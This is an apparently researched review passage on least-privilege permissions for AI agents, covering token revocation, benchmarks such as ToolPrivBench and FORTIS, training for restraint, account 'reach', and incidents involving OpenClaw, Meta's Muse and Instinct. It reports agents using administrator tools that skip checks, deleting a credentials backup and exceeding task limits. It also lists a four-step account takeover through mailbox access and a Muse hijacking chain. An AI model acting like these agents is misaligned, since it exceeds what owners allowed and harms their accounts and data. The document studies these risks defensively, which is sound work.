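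Finer permissions would help with some of this. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), such permissions are still uncommon in agents, and an agent called IronClaw has just four for the tools it runs in a sandbox. But Microsoft 365 has more than 300 permissions, including some limited to a single team or chat, and developers still ask for access to the whole organisation.

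### Access that nobody takes back

People soon notice when an agent's permissions are too narrow, because the agent fails at something. They have no reason to look for permissions it no longer needs, because those cause no trouble until somebody misuses them. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT supplier SHI, said in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve a specific problem, then "forget to go back and lock those permissions down".

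This is a supplier's impression, and he gave no figures. In the same article, Agustin Huerta of the technology company Globant said few organisations give agents much freedom to act. He said most let them collect records and write summaries or drafts. That limits what a forgotten agent can change, though it may still be able to read a great deal.

Each use of a Microsoft refresh token brings a new one, so an agent that checks a mailbox every night can keep its access for years without asking the user again, which makes that access easy to forget. Microsoft doesn't cancel the old token when it issues a new one. It tells developers to delete the old token securely, and if they don't, a copy may keep working until it expires.

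Li and colleagues found that most providers withdraw an application's access only after six months without use, and a few never do. Under a limit based on disuse, an application that still checks an account every night keeps its access, even if the user no longer cares about the job it does.

Many people change their password to lock others out, but this doesn't always work. As noted earlier, a password change revokes Google's mail tokens. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, this covers both access tokens and refresh tokens. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, by a writer from Material, a company that sells protection for Google Workspace, claims more broadly that stolen OAuth tokens "survive password resets" and "don't expire", which is too sweeping for Google's mail tokens. However, programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool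 for automating its own products, keep their access even if they read mail. So does the account connection on an Android phone if the user changed the password on that phone.

At Microsoft, whether a password change ends an application's access depends on where the application runs and who changes the password. When users change their own password, Microsoft cancels the tokens of programs on their devices if they logged in with that password. It doesn't cancel the tokens of applications that run on a company's server and can store a secret securely, which is how many online agents work. If an administrator resets the password, whether these server tokens keep working depends on which of Microsoft's control panels the administrator used. Microsoft doesn't cancel any of these tokens when a password expires. To be certain of ending access, the user or an administrator has to revoke the refresh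 tokens directly, which works in every case Microsoft lists.

Microsoft has also made it harder to connect new applications. Longo and colleagues report that in mid-2025 it changed its recommended settings so that an administrator has to approve outside applications. Microsoft also announced stricter default rules for access to Exchange, its mail and calendar service, due to reach customers worldwide between early June and early July 2026. Approval rules like these can block an application that requests too much access, but they are less effective against one that an administrator approved for good reason and then forgot.

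Permissions also build up inside the agent's own software. Many coding agents ask the user before running a command and offer to remember the answer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight coding agents store these answers, then measured the build-up in the four that save them as reusable rules. The researchers let each set of rules build up over a history of up to 64 ordinary tasks, then tested it on new actions that would have required approval at the start. The table shows the share of those actions that no longer required approval.

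| Agent | What it saves after an approval | Share allowed after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The command's main program | 84% |
| Codex | The opening part of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task, because approving one command also approves the tool that runs commands, and so every later command. Gemini CLI, from Google, went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. In both cases, a user who answered each question sensibly would soon stop being asked. Codex, from OpenAI, and OpenCode grew much more slowly, and Codex did about as well as OpenCode despite its looser rule. The figures depend on how similar the tasks are, so someone who repeats similar work all day could see a higher share.

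Even an exact rule can become outdated, because the same command may do something different after the files it uses have changed. Zhang and colleagues show that attackers can exploit this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security flaws that the makers of three released agent products had fixed. In five of them, the approval was valid when the user gave it but stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do.

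## How much access does a task need, and can an agent tell?

Yu and colleagues knew which permissions each step needed because they had designed the workflows. For an ordinary request, somebody has to work out which of a service's permissions it needs.

As with Gmail and the travel application, the available permissions are often broader than the task. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that needs to send $100 to Bob but gets permission to make transfers in general. The best anyone can do is choose the narrowest available permission that covers the task.

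One way to look for unneeded access is trial and error. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rule files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository. An attacker can use these files to make an agent request too much access. The program removes one permission at a time, runs the task again and tests the result. If the work passes both with and without the permission, the task didn't need it.

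This depends on good tests, and it can mislead when two permissions are interchangeable. The work still passes with either one removed, so the program would flag both as unnecessary, although the task needs one of them.

### Is there always one smallest grant?

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied how often a task has several smallest grants instead of one. The comparison rests on the operations that each grant allows:

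- *M*(*s*) is the set of operations that a permission *s* allows.
- A grant *F* can contain several permissions. Its footprint, *A*(*F*), is the set of all the operations they allow between them.
- A task *T* is also a set of operations. *F* is sufficient if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*), which means that the footprint includes every operation in the task.
- *F* is smaller than another grant *G* if *G* allows everything *F* does and something more.
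- A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller.

Some pairs of grants can't be ranked by size under these rules. Suppose an agent has to read a calendar, and the service offers only two permissions. One lets it read the calendar and contacts, and the other lets it read and change the calendar. Each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. Both are minimal, so the task has no single smallest grant.

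Xu found a real case in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large amounts of data, where a program that needs to read information about projects can use either of two minimal grants. In the table, a method is one operation that a program can request.

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

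Xu mainly uses the type of web request to decide what counts as a change, which may be why some changes are counted under a permission named "read-only". An owner who worries about leaks might prefer the first grant because it reaches fewer services, while one who worries that the agent will delete or overwrite data might prefer the second. Both choices are consistent with the principle of least privilege, which has no rule for ranking these risks.

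To see how common such cases are, Xu used Google's and Microsoft's tables of the operations each permission allows. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods. Microsoft's cover Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft 365 and related services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks had no unique minimal grant, depending on the type of account, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer permissions within each service.

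Xu generated these tasks from the tables and didn't observe them in use. A Google task consists of all the operations on one kind of resource, and a Microsoft task groups operations with similar addresses. The percentages therefore describe the two permission catalogues. They don't measure how often agents run into the problem, which might be never for an agent that mostly reads calendars and every day for one that administers a company's accounts.

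When a program has a choice of grants, they can differ greatly in how much they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, a program can use a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, one grant allows 248 operations and another allows 12,247. These are extreme cases. In a typical set of competing grants, the widest allows about twice as many operations as the narrowest at Google, and three to four times as many at Microsoft.

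A single score for each permission hides much of this. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. Two minimal grants for managing other programs' access both get a 4, although one allows 355 operations and the other 11. Both grants get the same rating in 67.4% of competing pairs for work accounts and 74.4% for applications that run with nobody signed in. But the ratings also match in about 61% of pairs where one grant is plainly smaller, so the scale is coarse in general.

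More detailed scores don't reliably show which of two grants is broader either. Xu compared grants by how many operations they allow, how many of those operations change something, how many services they cover and whether they include administrative functions. Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of Google's competing pairs, and for 15.7% to 23.4% of Microsoft's in the two modes with enough pairs to judge.

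Service providers could remove such conflicts by adding narrower permissions. If two grants are each sufficient for a task, the operations they share must include everything the task needs, so a permission covering only those operations would be smaller than either grant. For BigQuery, this would be a read-only permission for that service. Xu doubts that providers would want to offer every such permission, but many conflicts need only an intermediate permission within an existing area.

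Xu's result only partly weakens the principle of least privilege. About 70% of the Microsoft tasks and 97% of the Google ones have a single smallest grant. For the others, the principle still excludes every grant that adds something to a minimal one, but it doesn't determine which minimal grant to choose. A program that computes "the" smallest grant makes that choice without disclosing it. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

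Choosing the smallest grant at each step also works fairly well. Xu built 23,448 workflows of two to eight operations, each within a single Google service, and took the narrowest available grant at every step. In at least 98.8% of them, the combined grants were also minimal for the whole workflow. Access can therefore grow step by step without becoming excessive, provided each step gets the narrowest grant available.

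### Do agents use more powerful tools than they need?

Agents often have to choose among tools they have already been given. Several may be able to do the job, and some can do much more. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test of which tools agents choose. It has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, education and databases. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient, because an agent would be right to choose a powerful tool if the ordinary ones couldn't do the job.

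All the tools are simulated. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and it fails the test if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

In one scenario, the user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B tried an ordinary enrolment tool and got a message that the service was briefly unreachable and it should try again. It then used an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment through without the usual checks, although two other ordinary tools were still available.

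The table shows how often each of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early. The figures for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM are calculated here from the paper's results for five types of risk.

| Model | Scenarios with a powerful tool used too early |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% |
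| Kimi K2.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% |

The two smallest models did worst, but size doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. Results also varied with the type of power. Qwen3.5-397B used administrator rights too early in 42% of the scenarios that offered them and skipped safety checks in 46%, but it chose a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary in only 13%.

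Tool errors account for much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios. It turned to one in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running three small models with and without the errors. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a powerful one in 8.1% of scenarios. With the errors, it used one too early in 56.6%. The figures for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6.1% and 63.4%. These two models seem to have little preference for powerful tools until a tool fails.

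Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, scored 12.9% with or without errors. Yang and colleagues found a score of 56% for the same model, so the way researchers run a model can greatly affect its score.

The test makes ordinary tools fail far more often than most real services do, so agents would probably overreach less in everyday use. But the test is also lenient, because it doesn't count an agent's use of a powerful tool after each of the three ordinary tools has failed once, even though any of them would have worked on a second try. When Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too, the figure for Kimi K2.5 rose from 18.0% to 87.3%. The second figure matters more to a company that wants its agent to stay away from administrator tools.

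### What happens when the request is vague?

Models can choose too much power even when no tool has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to name the skills and tools they would use, without running them, in tests covering e-mail, online shopping and computer files. Each skill and tool belongs to one of five levels of power, which the models don't see, ranging from looking at something to administering it or changing it in bulk.

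In the first part, a model reads short descriptions of 20 skills and picks one for each of 600 requests. Its instructions don't mention least privilege. In the second part, for each of 1,543 requests, the model receives a skill and its full instructions, including what the skill may not do. It then picks tools from a list of 56 or 62.

A model fails if it chooses more access than the request needs or gives no usable answer. In the first part, failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. In the second, they ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4, although about a third of GPT-5.4's failures there were missing or unreadable answers. The wording of the request affected failure rates much more than the choice of model did.

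| Type of request | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill: clear wording | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Choosing a skill: wording suggests a wider job than necessary | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Choosing tools: clear wording | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| Choosing tools: a broader tool needs fewer details | 75.0% | 97.8% |
| Choosing tools: request close to the skill's limits | 71.1% | 96.0% |

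Gemini 3 Flash had both the lowest and the highest failure rates for choosing tools. It failed on 4.5% of clear requests and on 97.8% of requests where a broader tool was more convenient. For example, a narrow tool may need the name of a folder and a file, while a broad one works on everything in the account. The model evidently could find the right tools, but didn't when a broader one was easier to use.

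Some of the failures are debatable. If a request sounds as though it covers a whole mailbox, a model that chooses a skill for the whole mailbox may have understood the user correctly. The second part also counts a choice as excessive if it includes any tool outside the reference answer, even one no more powerful than the others.

Li and colleagues' figures suggest that models sometimes choose too little access, although the researchers conclude that models err "always toward more privilege, never toward less". Between 17% and 29% of the answers in the second part were neither exact matches nor failures, and under the paper's scoring rules these must be answers with too little access. A model that chooses too few tools can't finish the job, but FORTIS doesn't count this as a failure.

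Coding agents have similar trouble with vague requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model and found that an incomplete request seldom makes the agent fail. Instead, the agent guesses what the user wants. In these tests, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one limit on what the agent should do.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked four agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was a backup of credentials. Three agents deleted the backup. The user never said to leave it alone, but people rarely list everything an agent mustn't touch.

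### Can a model write its own permissions?

A more ambitious approach is to have the model decide what access it needs before it starts. The software could then block everything else. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks. The model reads the request, looks at the files and lists which ones the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether the agent can finish the task with the model's list, and whether an attack would succeed.

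Models left out files that the job needed and granted access to files it didn't need, including sensitive ones, often in the same list. Needed files are easy to miss because a single command can depend on several that the user never mentions. For instance, a model might let the agent run a script but omit the settings file that the script reads. Making models more cautious would reduce unnecessary access, but they would also leave out more of the files the job needs.

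Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently, whether that was granting too much access or too little.

Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first works through the task and lists everything the agent might need, then checks whether the task requires each item and whether the item is sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little access, and attacks succeeded less often for every model tested. Finding what a task needs and rejecting what it doesn't need seem to be separate skills, and models do better when they don't have to use both at once.

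### Why did six models choose well in another test?

Xu also had six leading models, each from a different company, choose among grants for 285 Microsoft Graph tasks. Every option was sufficient, but some were minimal and others strictly larger, and none were labeled as such. In 1,708 decisions, the models picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. That seems at odds with failure rates of 50% or more on FORTIS, but the two tests give models different tasks.

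| Test | The model's job | Does it have an instruction to keep access low? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Pick one grant from a list where all are sufficient | Yes | 99.0% of choices minimal |
| AuthBench | Write file permissions for a task | Yes | Both missing and unneeded permissions |
| ToolPrivBench | Complete a task while ordinary tools fail at first | Not in the main test | Powerful tool used too early in 3% to 65% of scenarios |
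| FORTIS | Pick a skill, or the tools for a given skill | Not when picking a skill | Failure in 36% to 53% of skill choices and 45% to 67% of tool choices |

In Xu's test, the model's only task is to keep access low. It can't ask for too little, because every grant on the list is sufficient. Xu chose this design to isolate the choice between sufficient grants. An agent at work has to build its own request, usually while trying to finish a job, without being told which options are enough.

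The 99.0% figure also doesn't reflect the differences between minimal grants. The models chose the grant with the fewest operations in 74.1% of decisions. In 22.1%, they chose a grant that another option equalled or beat on all four of Xu's measures. Nearly all of these choices still counted as minimal, because the better option allowed some operation that the chosen grant didn't.

In a separate experiment, every option was minimal, and Xu varied how much information the models received. Given only the names of the permissions, the models chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. This rose to 79.9% when they were shown how many operations each grant allowed. Names are a poor guide to what permissions allow, and an agent requesting access usually has little other information.

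Models can therefore compare grants well when they are given the options and asked for the smallest. They are much less reliable at working out what a task needs, or at declining a more powerful tool that would finish the job sooner. A developer could have software list the sufficient grants and let the model choose the smallest, but the software would need to know what the task requires.

### Does it help to label powerful tools?

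ToolPrivBench gives models only a name and a description for each tool, so they may not identify which tools are more powerful. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by adding a label to every description, such as "Privilege: write, cost 3/10" for an ordinary tool or "administer, cost 8/10" for a powerful one. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under four conditions: with the labels, with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, with both, and with neither. The instruction also required models to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using anything more powerful.

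The labels reduced early use of powerful tools in every model where it was common. For Qwen3.5-397B, it fell from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1% with the labels, 9.9% with the instruction alone, and 2.9% with both. To check that the extra text itself wasn't responsible, the researchers also tried labels that gave each tool's typical response time. These helped none of the models, and DeepSeek-v3.2 got considerably worse.

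However, the labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful tool. It retried the first tool only when it had both the labels and the instruction, and the retry worked.

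The next table shows the share of scenarios that each model completed without using a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
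| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone made little difference for most models, and three models did worse with the labels and the instruction together than with the instruction alone. Llama's results fell largely because it started calling tools that didn't exist. Claude's figures were low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately left the powerful tools alone. This counts as an unfinished task in the test, though many owners would be happy with it.

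The labels were also better than most companies could expect to have. A language model wrote them, and in every scenario their values perfectly separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones. Accuracy may not matter much, since replacing 30% of the values with random numbers preserved most of the effect in a smaller test on two models. But this also means models will follow a wrong label, so an attacker who can edit a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

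### Can training teach restraint?

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to be enough to stop models from using powerful tools too early. Yang and colleagues used an existing method to train two small models to refuse harmful requests, and both became much better at refusing. But the share of scenarios in which they used powerful tools too early rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for Ministral-8B. A request to enrol a student isn't harmful, so training a model to spot harmful requests doesn't teach it to handle that request differently.

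They then trained models to prefer ordinary tools. The models first learned from worked examples and then practised on simulated tasks, where they got the highest reward for finishing with ordinary tools and a penalty for using a powerful one too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. But in both the simulated tasks and the test, ordinary tools failed on the first call and worked on the second, so the model may partly have learned that retrying works in this set-up.

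Tu and Tu (2026) provide a better check in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, because they trained a model on one kind of task and tested it on others. They used Qwen3.5-4B and 1,500 tasks involving a terminal and MCP tools. They rate each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, rather than on a single scale. The six are changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and making lasting changes.

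Each task has its own allowance for each kind. If **z** is the highest level the agent reached on each of the six and **z**ᵣ is the task's allowance, the excess is

max(**z** − **z**ᵣ, 0),

calculated separately for each kind. An agent with a job that involves changing a file loses nothing for doing so, but it can't make up for reading a password by changing fewer files. The six scores avoid some of the problems that Xu found with a single scale, although people still have to set the allowances.

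On 500 new tasks, the trained model finished the job without exceeding its allowance in 98.48% of attempts, up from 64.36% before training. Much of the gain came from finishing more tasks, since the share of attempts that exceeded the allowance fell only from 4.56% to 0.79%. The result is somewhat inflated, because Tu and Tu trained the model three times and picked the best version using 206 of the same 500 tasks. On those 206, the chosen version scored 97.63% and the other two scored about 86%.

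Little of this carried over to ToolPrivBench, where the trained model used powerful tools too early in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. Among the FORTIS tool choices that could be compared, the excessive share fell only from 43.28% to 40.72%. The model had learned restraint in environments like the ones it was trained in, but not how to respond when a tool fails.

Tu and Tu then trained it on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench without copying its scenarios. Its rate on ToolPrivBench fell to 38.05%, and to 26.65% when it was also instructed to use the least privilege. The original model's rate with the same instruction was 41.2%, so training and the instruction worked better together than either did alone. Even with the instruction, the trained model still chose a powerful tool too early in more than a quarter of scenarios, and Tu and Tu recommend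 keeping permission checks and sandboxes around it.

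## Why is the combined access worth more to an attacker than its parts?

An agent that always chose the narrowest permission that was enough could still hold a dangerous combination of accounts, because access to some accounts gives access to others. Most websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and anyone who can read the mailbox can use that link. An attacker can therefore take over an account in four steps with only permission to read mail, which looks modest on a consent screen because it doesn't let the holder send, change or delete anything.

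1. The attacker searches the mailbox for receipts and newsletters, which show where the owner has accounts.
2. At one of those sites, the attacker enters the owner's e-mail address and clicks "forgot password".
3. The site e-mails a link or a code to the owner.
4. The attacker reads the message, sets a new password and logs in.

Other kinds of access can also expose credentials. People save password lists and configuration files containing keys in cloud drives, and colleagues paste passwords into chat. An agent with terminal access can read the tokens saved in the user's folders.

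Reach is everything that the holder of a grant can get to by repeating such steps. It can be worked out in rounds:

- *R*₀ is the set of accounts the agent is connected to.
- *R*₁ adds every account that someone can open with what is in *R*₀.
- *R*₂ adds every account that someone can open with what is in *R*₁, and so on.

The reach is the set that remains when another round adds nothing.

### A worked example

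In an invented example, an assistant is connected to its owner's mail, cloud drive and chat. Ten other accounts, including several shops, an airline and a tax service, send their password resets to the mailbox. The drive holds a file with two API keys, each for a different service. The assistant's three direct connections therefore give it a reach of 3 + 10 + 2 = 15 accounts and services.

| Connected account | What it opens | Reach of this account alone | Reach left if the owner disconnects it |
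|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Ten accounts, by password reset | 11 | 4 |
| Drive | Two services, by API key | 3 | 12 |
| Chat | Nothing further | 1 | 14 |

Most of the risk comes from the mailbox, although the owner approved three connections and may think of the risk as equal to that of three accounts. Disconnecting the drive and chat would still leave a reach of 11.

So far, the combined access is worth exactly the sum of its parts, since 11 + 3 + 1 is also 15. It becomes worth more when opening an account requires access to two others. Suppose the owner's payroll account sends a reset link by e-mail and then a code by chat. An attacker with both the mailbox and the chat account can open payroll, which neither would open alone, so the reach rises to 16. Getting into both would otherwise take two break-ins, but an attacker who controls the assistant needs only one.

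The payroll account is also a reason not to give an assistant all its access at once. Login codes usually expire within minutes, so an assistant that had access to mail on Monday and chat on Tuesday could not open the account. The ten ordinary resets are harder to prevent by separating access in time, because a few minutes in the mailbox are enough to set a new password, which keeps working after the mailbox access ends.

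Fifteen is a rough guide, because it gives a photo-printing account the same weight as a tax service and is right only if a reset e-mail is all an attacker needs. If six of the ten accounts also ask for a code from an app on the owner's phone, the number falls to nine. The owner could reduce it to seven by deleting the file of keys, without changing the assistant's permissions.

Reach can also grow while the permissions stay the same. Each time the owner uses the same e-mail address to open an account at another shop, the assistant's reach may go up by one. This isn't privilege creep, because the assistant may still need its access to the mailbox every day, so the change would not show up in the measures of unneeded permissions described earlier.

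### Why does reviewing permissions one at a time miss this?

A reviewer who checks the assistant's permissions one by one asks whether its work requires each of them. The reviewer approves reading mail, reading the drive and using chat, but never considers payroll because it isn't on the list.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is still necessary for agents but no longer enough, because each permission in a chain "may appear innocuous in isolation". It proposes an additional rule, least autonomy, which limits the combined permissions of an agent and the other agents it can influence.

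His model covers the agents in a company rather than one person's linked accounts, but the calculation is much like the one for reach. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The model keeps only the links that could connect distant enough parts of the company. If *A*(*V*) is the set of actions assigned to agent *V*, the effective autonomy of agent *U* is

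*E*(*U*) = the union of *A*(*V*) for *U* itself and every agent *V* that *U* can influence, directly or through others.

The model also needs a measure of distance. Parisel draws the company as a tree, with the whole company at the top and single resources, such as a file or a queue of requests, at the bottom. If *D* is the depth of the lowest unit that contains two resources, the distance between them is

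*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *F* is between 1 and 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data. In his example, two sensitive resources in different parts of the finance department are about 0.05 apart. One in finance and one in engineering are about 0.22 apart, and one in operations and one in the legal department are 0.875 apart. The company allows no agent a combination more than 0.5 apart.

One agent in the example can write audit evidence and read files held for legal cases. A reviewer might approve either permission on its own, but the two are 0.875 apart, so the agent exceeds the limit. The check covers every pair of actions an agent holds or could acquire through other agents, so it can find a problem that reviewing each permission separately would miss.

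In another case, two agents both stay within the limit. The first handles wire transfers and writes approvals to a queue. The second reads the queue and a document in the engineering department. An approval in the queue releases that document, so the first agent can give the second access to it. Parisel calls this collusion, although it could happen because an attacker had taken over one of the agents or somebody had connected them badly.

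The model finds this case with a separate list of "gates", which records where approval in one place gives access somewhere else. A mailbox that receives the reset link for a payroll account is a gate in much the same sense. But someone has to compile the list, and Parisel leaves open how. Compiling it is probably the hardest part in practice, since few people could name every account their mailbox can reset.

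Parisel illustrates the theory with this invented company but doesn't test it on a real one. The model is conservative by design, so it would flag some combinations that nobody could exploit. It also assigns a distance of zero between reading and deleting the same file, which makes it a poor guide to how much damage an action could do. It supports the case for reviewing permissions together, but it can't show how often reviewing them separately misses something serious.

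### Malware that took an OpenClaw user's files

In February 2026, the cybersecurity company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied the OpenClaw files from a user's computer. The malware was an infostealer, a program that searches a computer for passwords and other secrets and sends them to an attacker. The table shows what the malware copied.

| File | Contents | What a thief might do with it |
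|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | The owner's e-mail address, the location of the agent's working folder, and the token for OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway | Connect to the Gateway from elsewhere, if it accepts outside connections, or pose as the owner's own software |
| device.json | The public and private keys of the owner's device | Sign messages as that device, and perhaps get into cloud services paired with it |
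| soul.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md | The agent's standing instructions and its notes | Learn about the owner's work, private messages and appointments |

The Gateway token may have been less useful than it sounds. According to SC Media's *Infostealer exfiltrates sensitive OpenClaw files*, an attacker could use the token to connect only if port 18789, the Gateway's entry point on the network, was exposed. The port isn't exposed by default, so unless the owner had changed that setting, the attacker would also have needed some other way onto the machine.

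Hudson Rock considers the private key perhaps the most serious loss. It also warns that a thief could combine the files into a "total compromise" of the owner's digital identity, a warning that comes from an automated assessment by its own AI system. The report documents the theft of the files but no later use of them. Hudson Rock also infers what the memory files contained, partly from an instruction for the agent to be bold about reading and organising the owner's information.

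The malware had no component made for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock says it collected files by type and folder name. Alon Gal, the company's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer known since late 2018, about seven years before OpenClaw's first release. Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names the malware looked for, so someone may have added it to an existing list, which would have taken far less work than writing malware for a new product.

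Hudson Rock expects criminals to build dedicated tools for reading agents' files, as they have for the Chrome browser and the messaging app Telegram. The company sells protection against infostealers, but its prediction seems reasonable. The theft already shows that a new agent isn't safe just because few attackers have studied it. The agent's keys and its notes about the owner were in one folder, so a general-purpose program could easily take them together.

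### A flaw in Meta's Muse

On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send e-mail, book travel and buy things. A Mac version followed on 17 September. With the owner's permission, it can use the computer's files, messages, notes and calendar. Four days after the Mac version's release, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who founded the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed a flaw in it.

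Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, describes how an attack would work.

1. Malware is already running under the owner's account. It needs no special permissions from macOS.
2. The malware changes an undocumented setting that determines where Muse sends speech to be turned into text.
3. Muse contacts the attacker's address instead of Meta's, and the attacker captures the token used to control the agent.
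4. The attacker uses the token to give the agent orders.

In his demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan from the phone. The flaw was in the Mac app, but the agent's connection to the phone let the attacker reach the phone too.

Meta removed the setting from the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. That means a program already on the computer could gain rights it had not been given, but an attacker could not use the flaw alone to break into a stranger's Mac. This made the flaw less dangerous than one that works over the internet, but Wardle pointed out that an attacker could get the malware onto the computer by tricking its owner into pasting in a command.

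Meta had protected the credentials for connected services more carefully. Each user's agent runs in a closed part of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, and Meta stores the credentials separately. A program called Sentinel approves each action on a connected service and inserts the real token only as the request leaves, so the agent never holds it. The flaw Wardle found did not defeat this protection.

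This design prevents an attacker from copying the credentials, but an attacker who can give the agent orders may not need a copy. Sentinel would still have to detect that an order to search the owner's mail came from the wrong person. Wardle's demonstration involved the phone rather than connected mail or shopping accounts, so it doesn't show how many of the attacker's orders Sentinel would have stopped.

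### One agent with the password and the code

Many websites guard against stolen passwords by asking for a second proof of identity, often a short code sent to the user. This works because a thief who has the password usually can't read the code. But if an agent has access to both, an attacker who controls the agent can get both.

Instinct, a personal assistant from the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology, takes instructions by text message or phone call. It runs on a cloud computer with a browser, the user's connected accounts and stored credentials, according to *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent* by Fingerprint, which sells bot-detection software. Fingerprint says that to log in to a site that asks for a code, Instinct enters the user's password, texts the user for the code, and types in the reply. The user can therefore refuse, and may become suspicious if a request arrives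 when they haven't given Instinct a task.

How much a login code protects an account depends on where the site sends it. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* reports that Instinct can connect to e-mail, messaging and the screen. If a site e-mails its code to a connected inbox, the agent can read it without asking anyone. The code would then add little to a stored password's protection against an attacker who controls the agent. A physical security key would still help, because the user has to touch it.

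Disconnecting the inbox stops the agent from receiving new codes, but it may not remove the messages the agent has already copied. According to Libero Quotidiano, one user received a summary of his e-mails a few hours after he disconnected Instinct from his Google account. The assistant told him that it had stored the messages unencrypted to search later. A model's description of its own storage is weak evidence, but Instinct's terms of service also allowed the company to keep using data it had already indexed.

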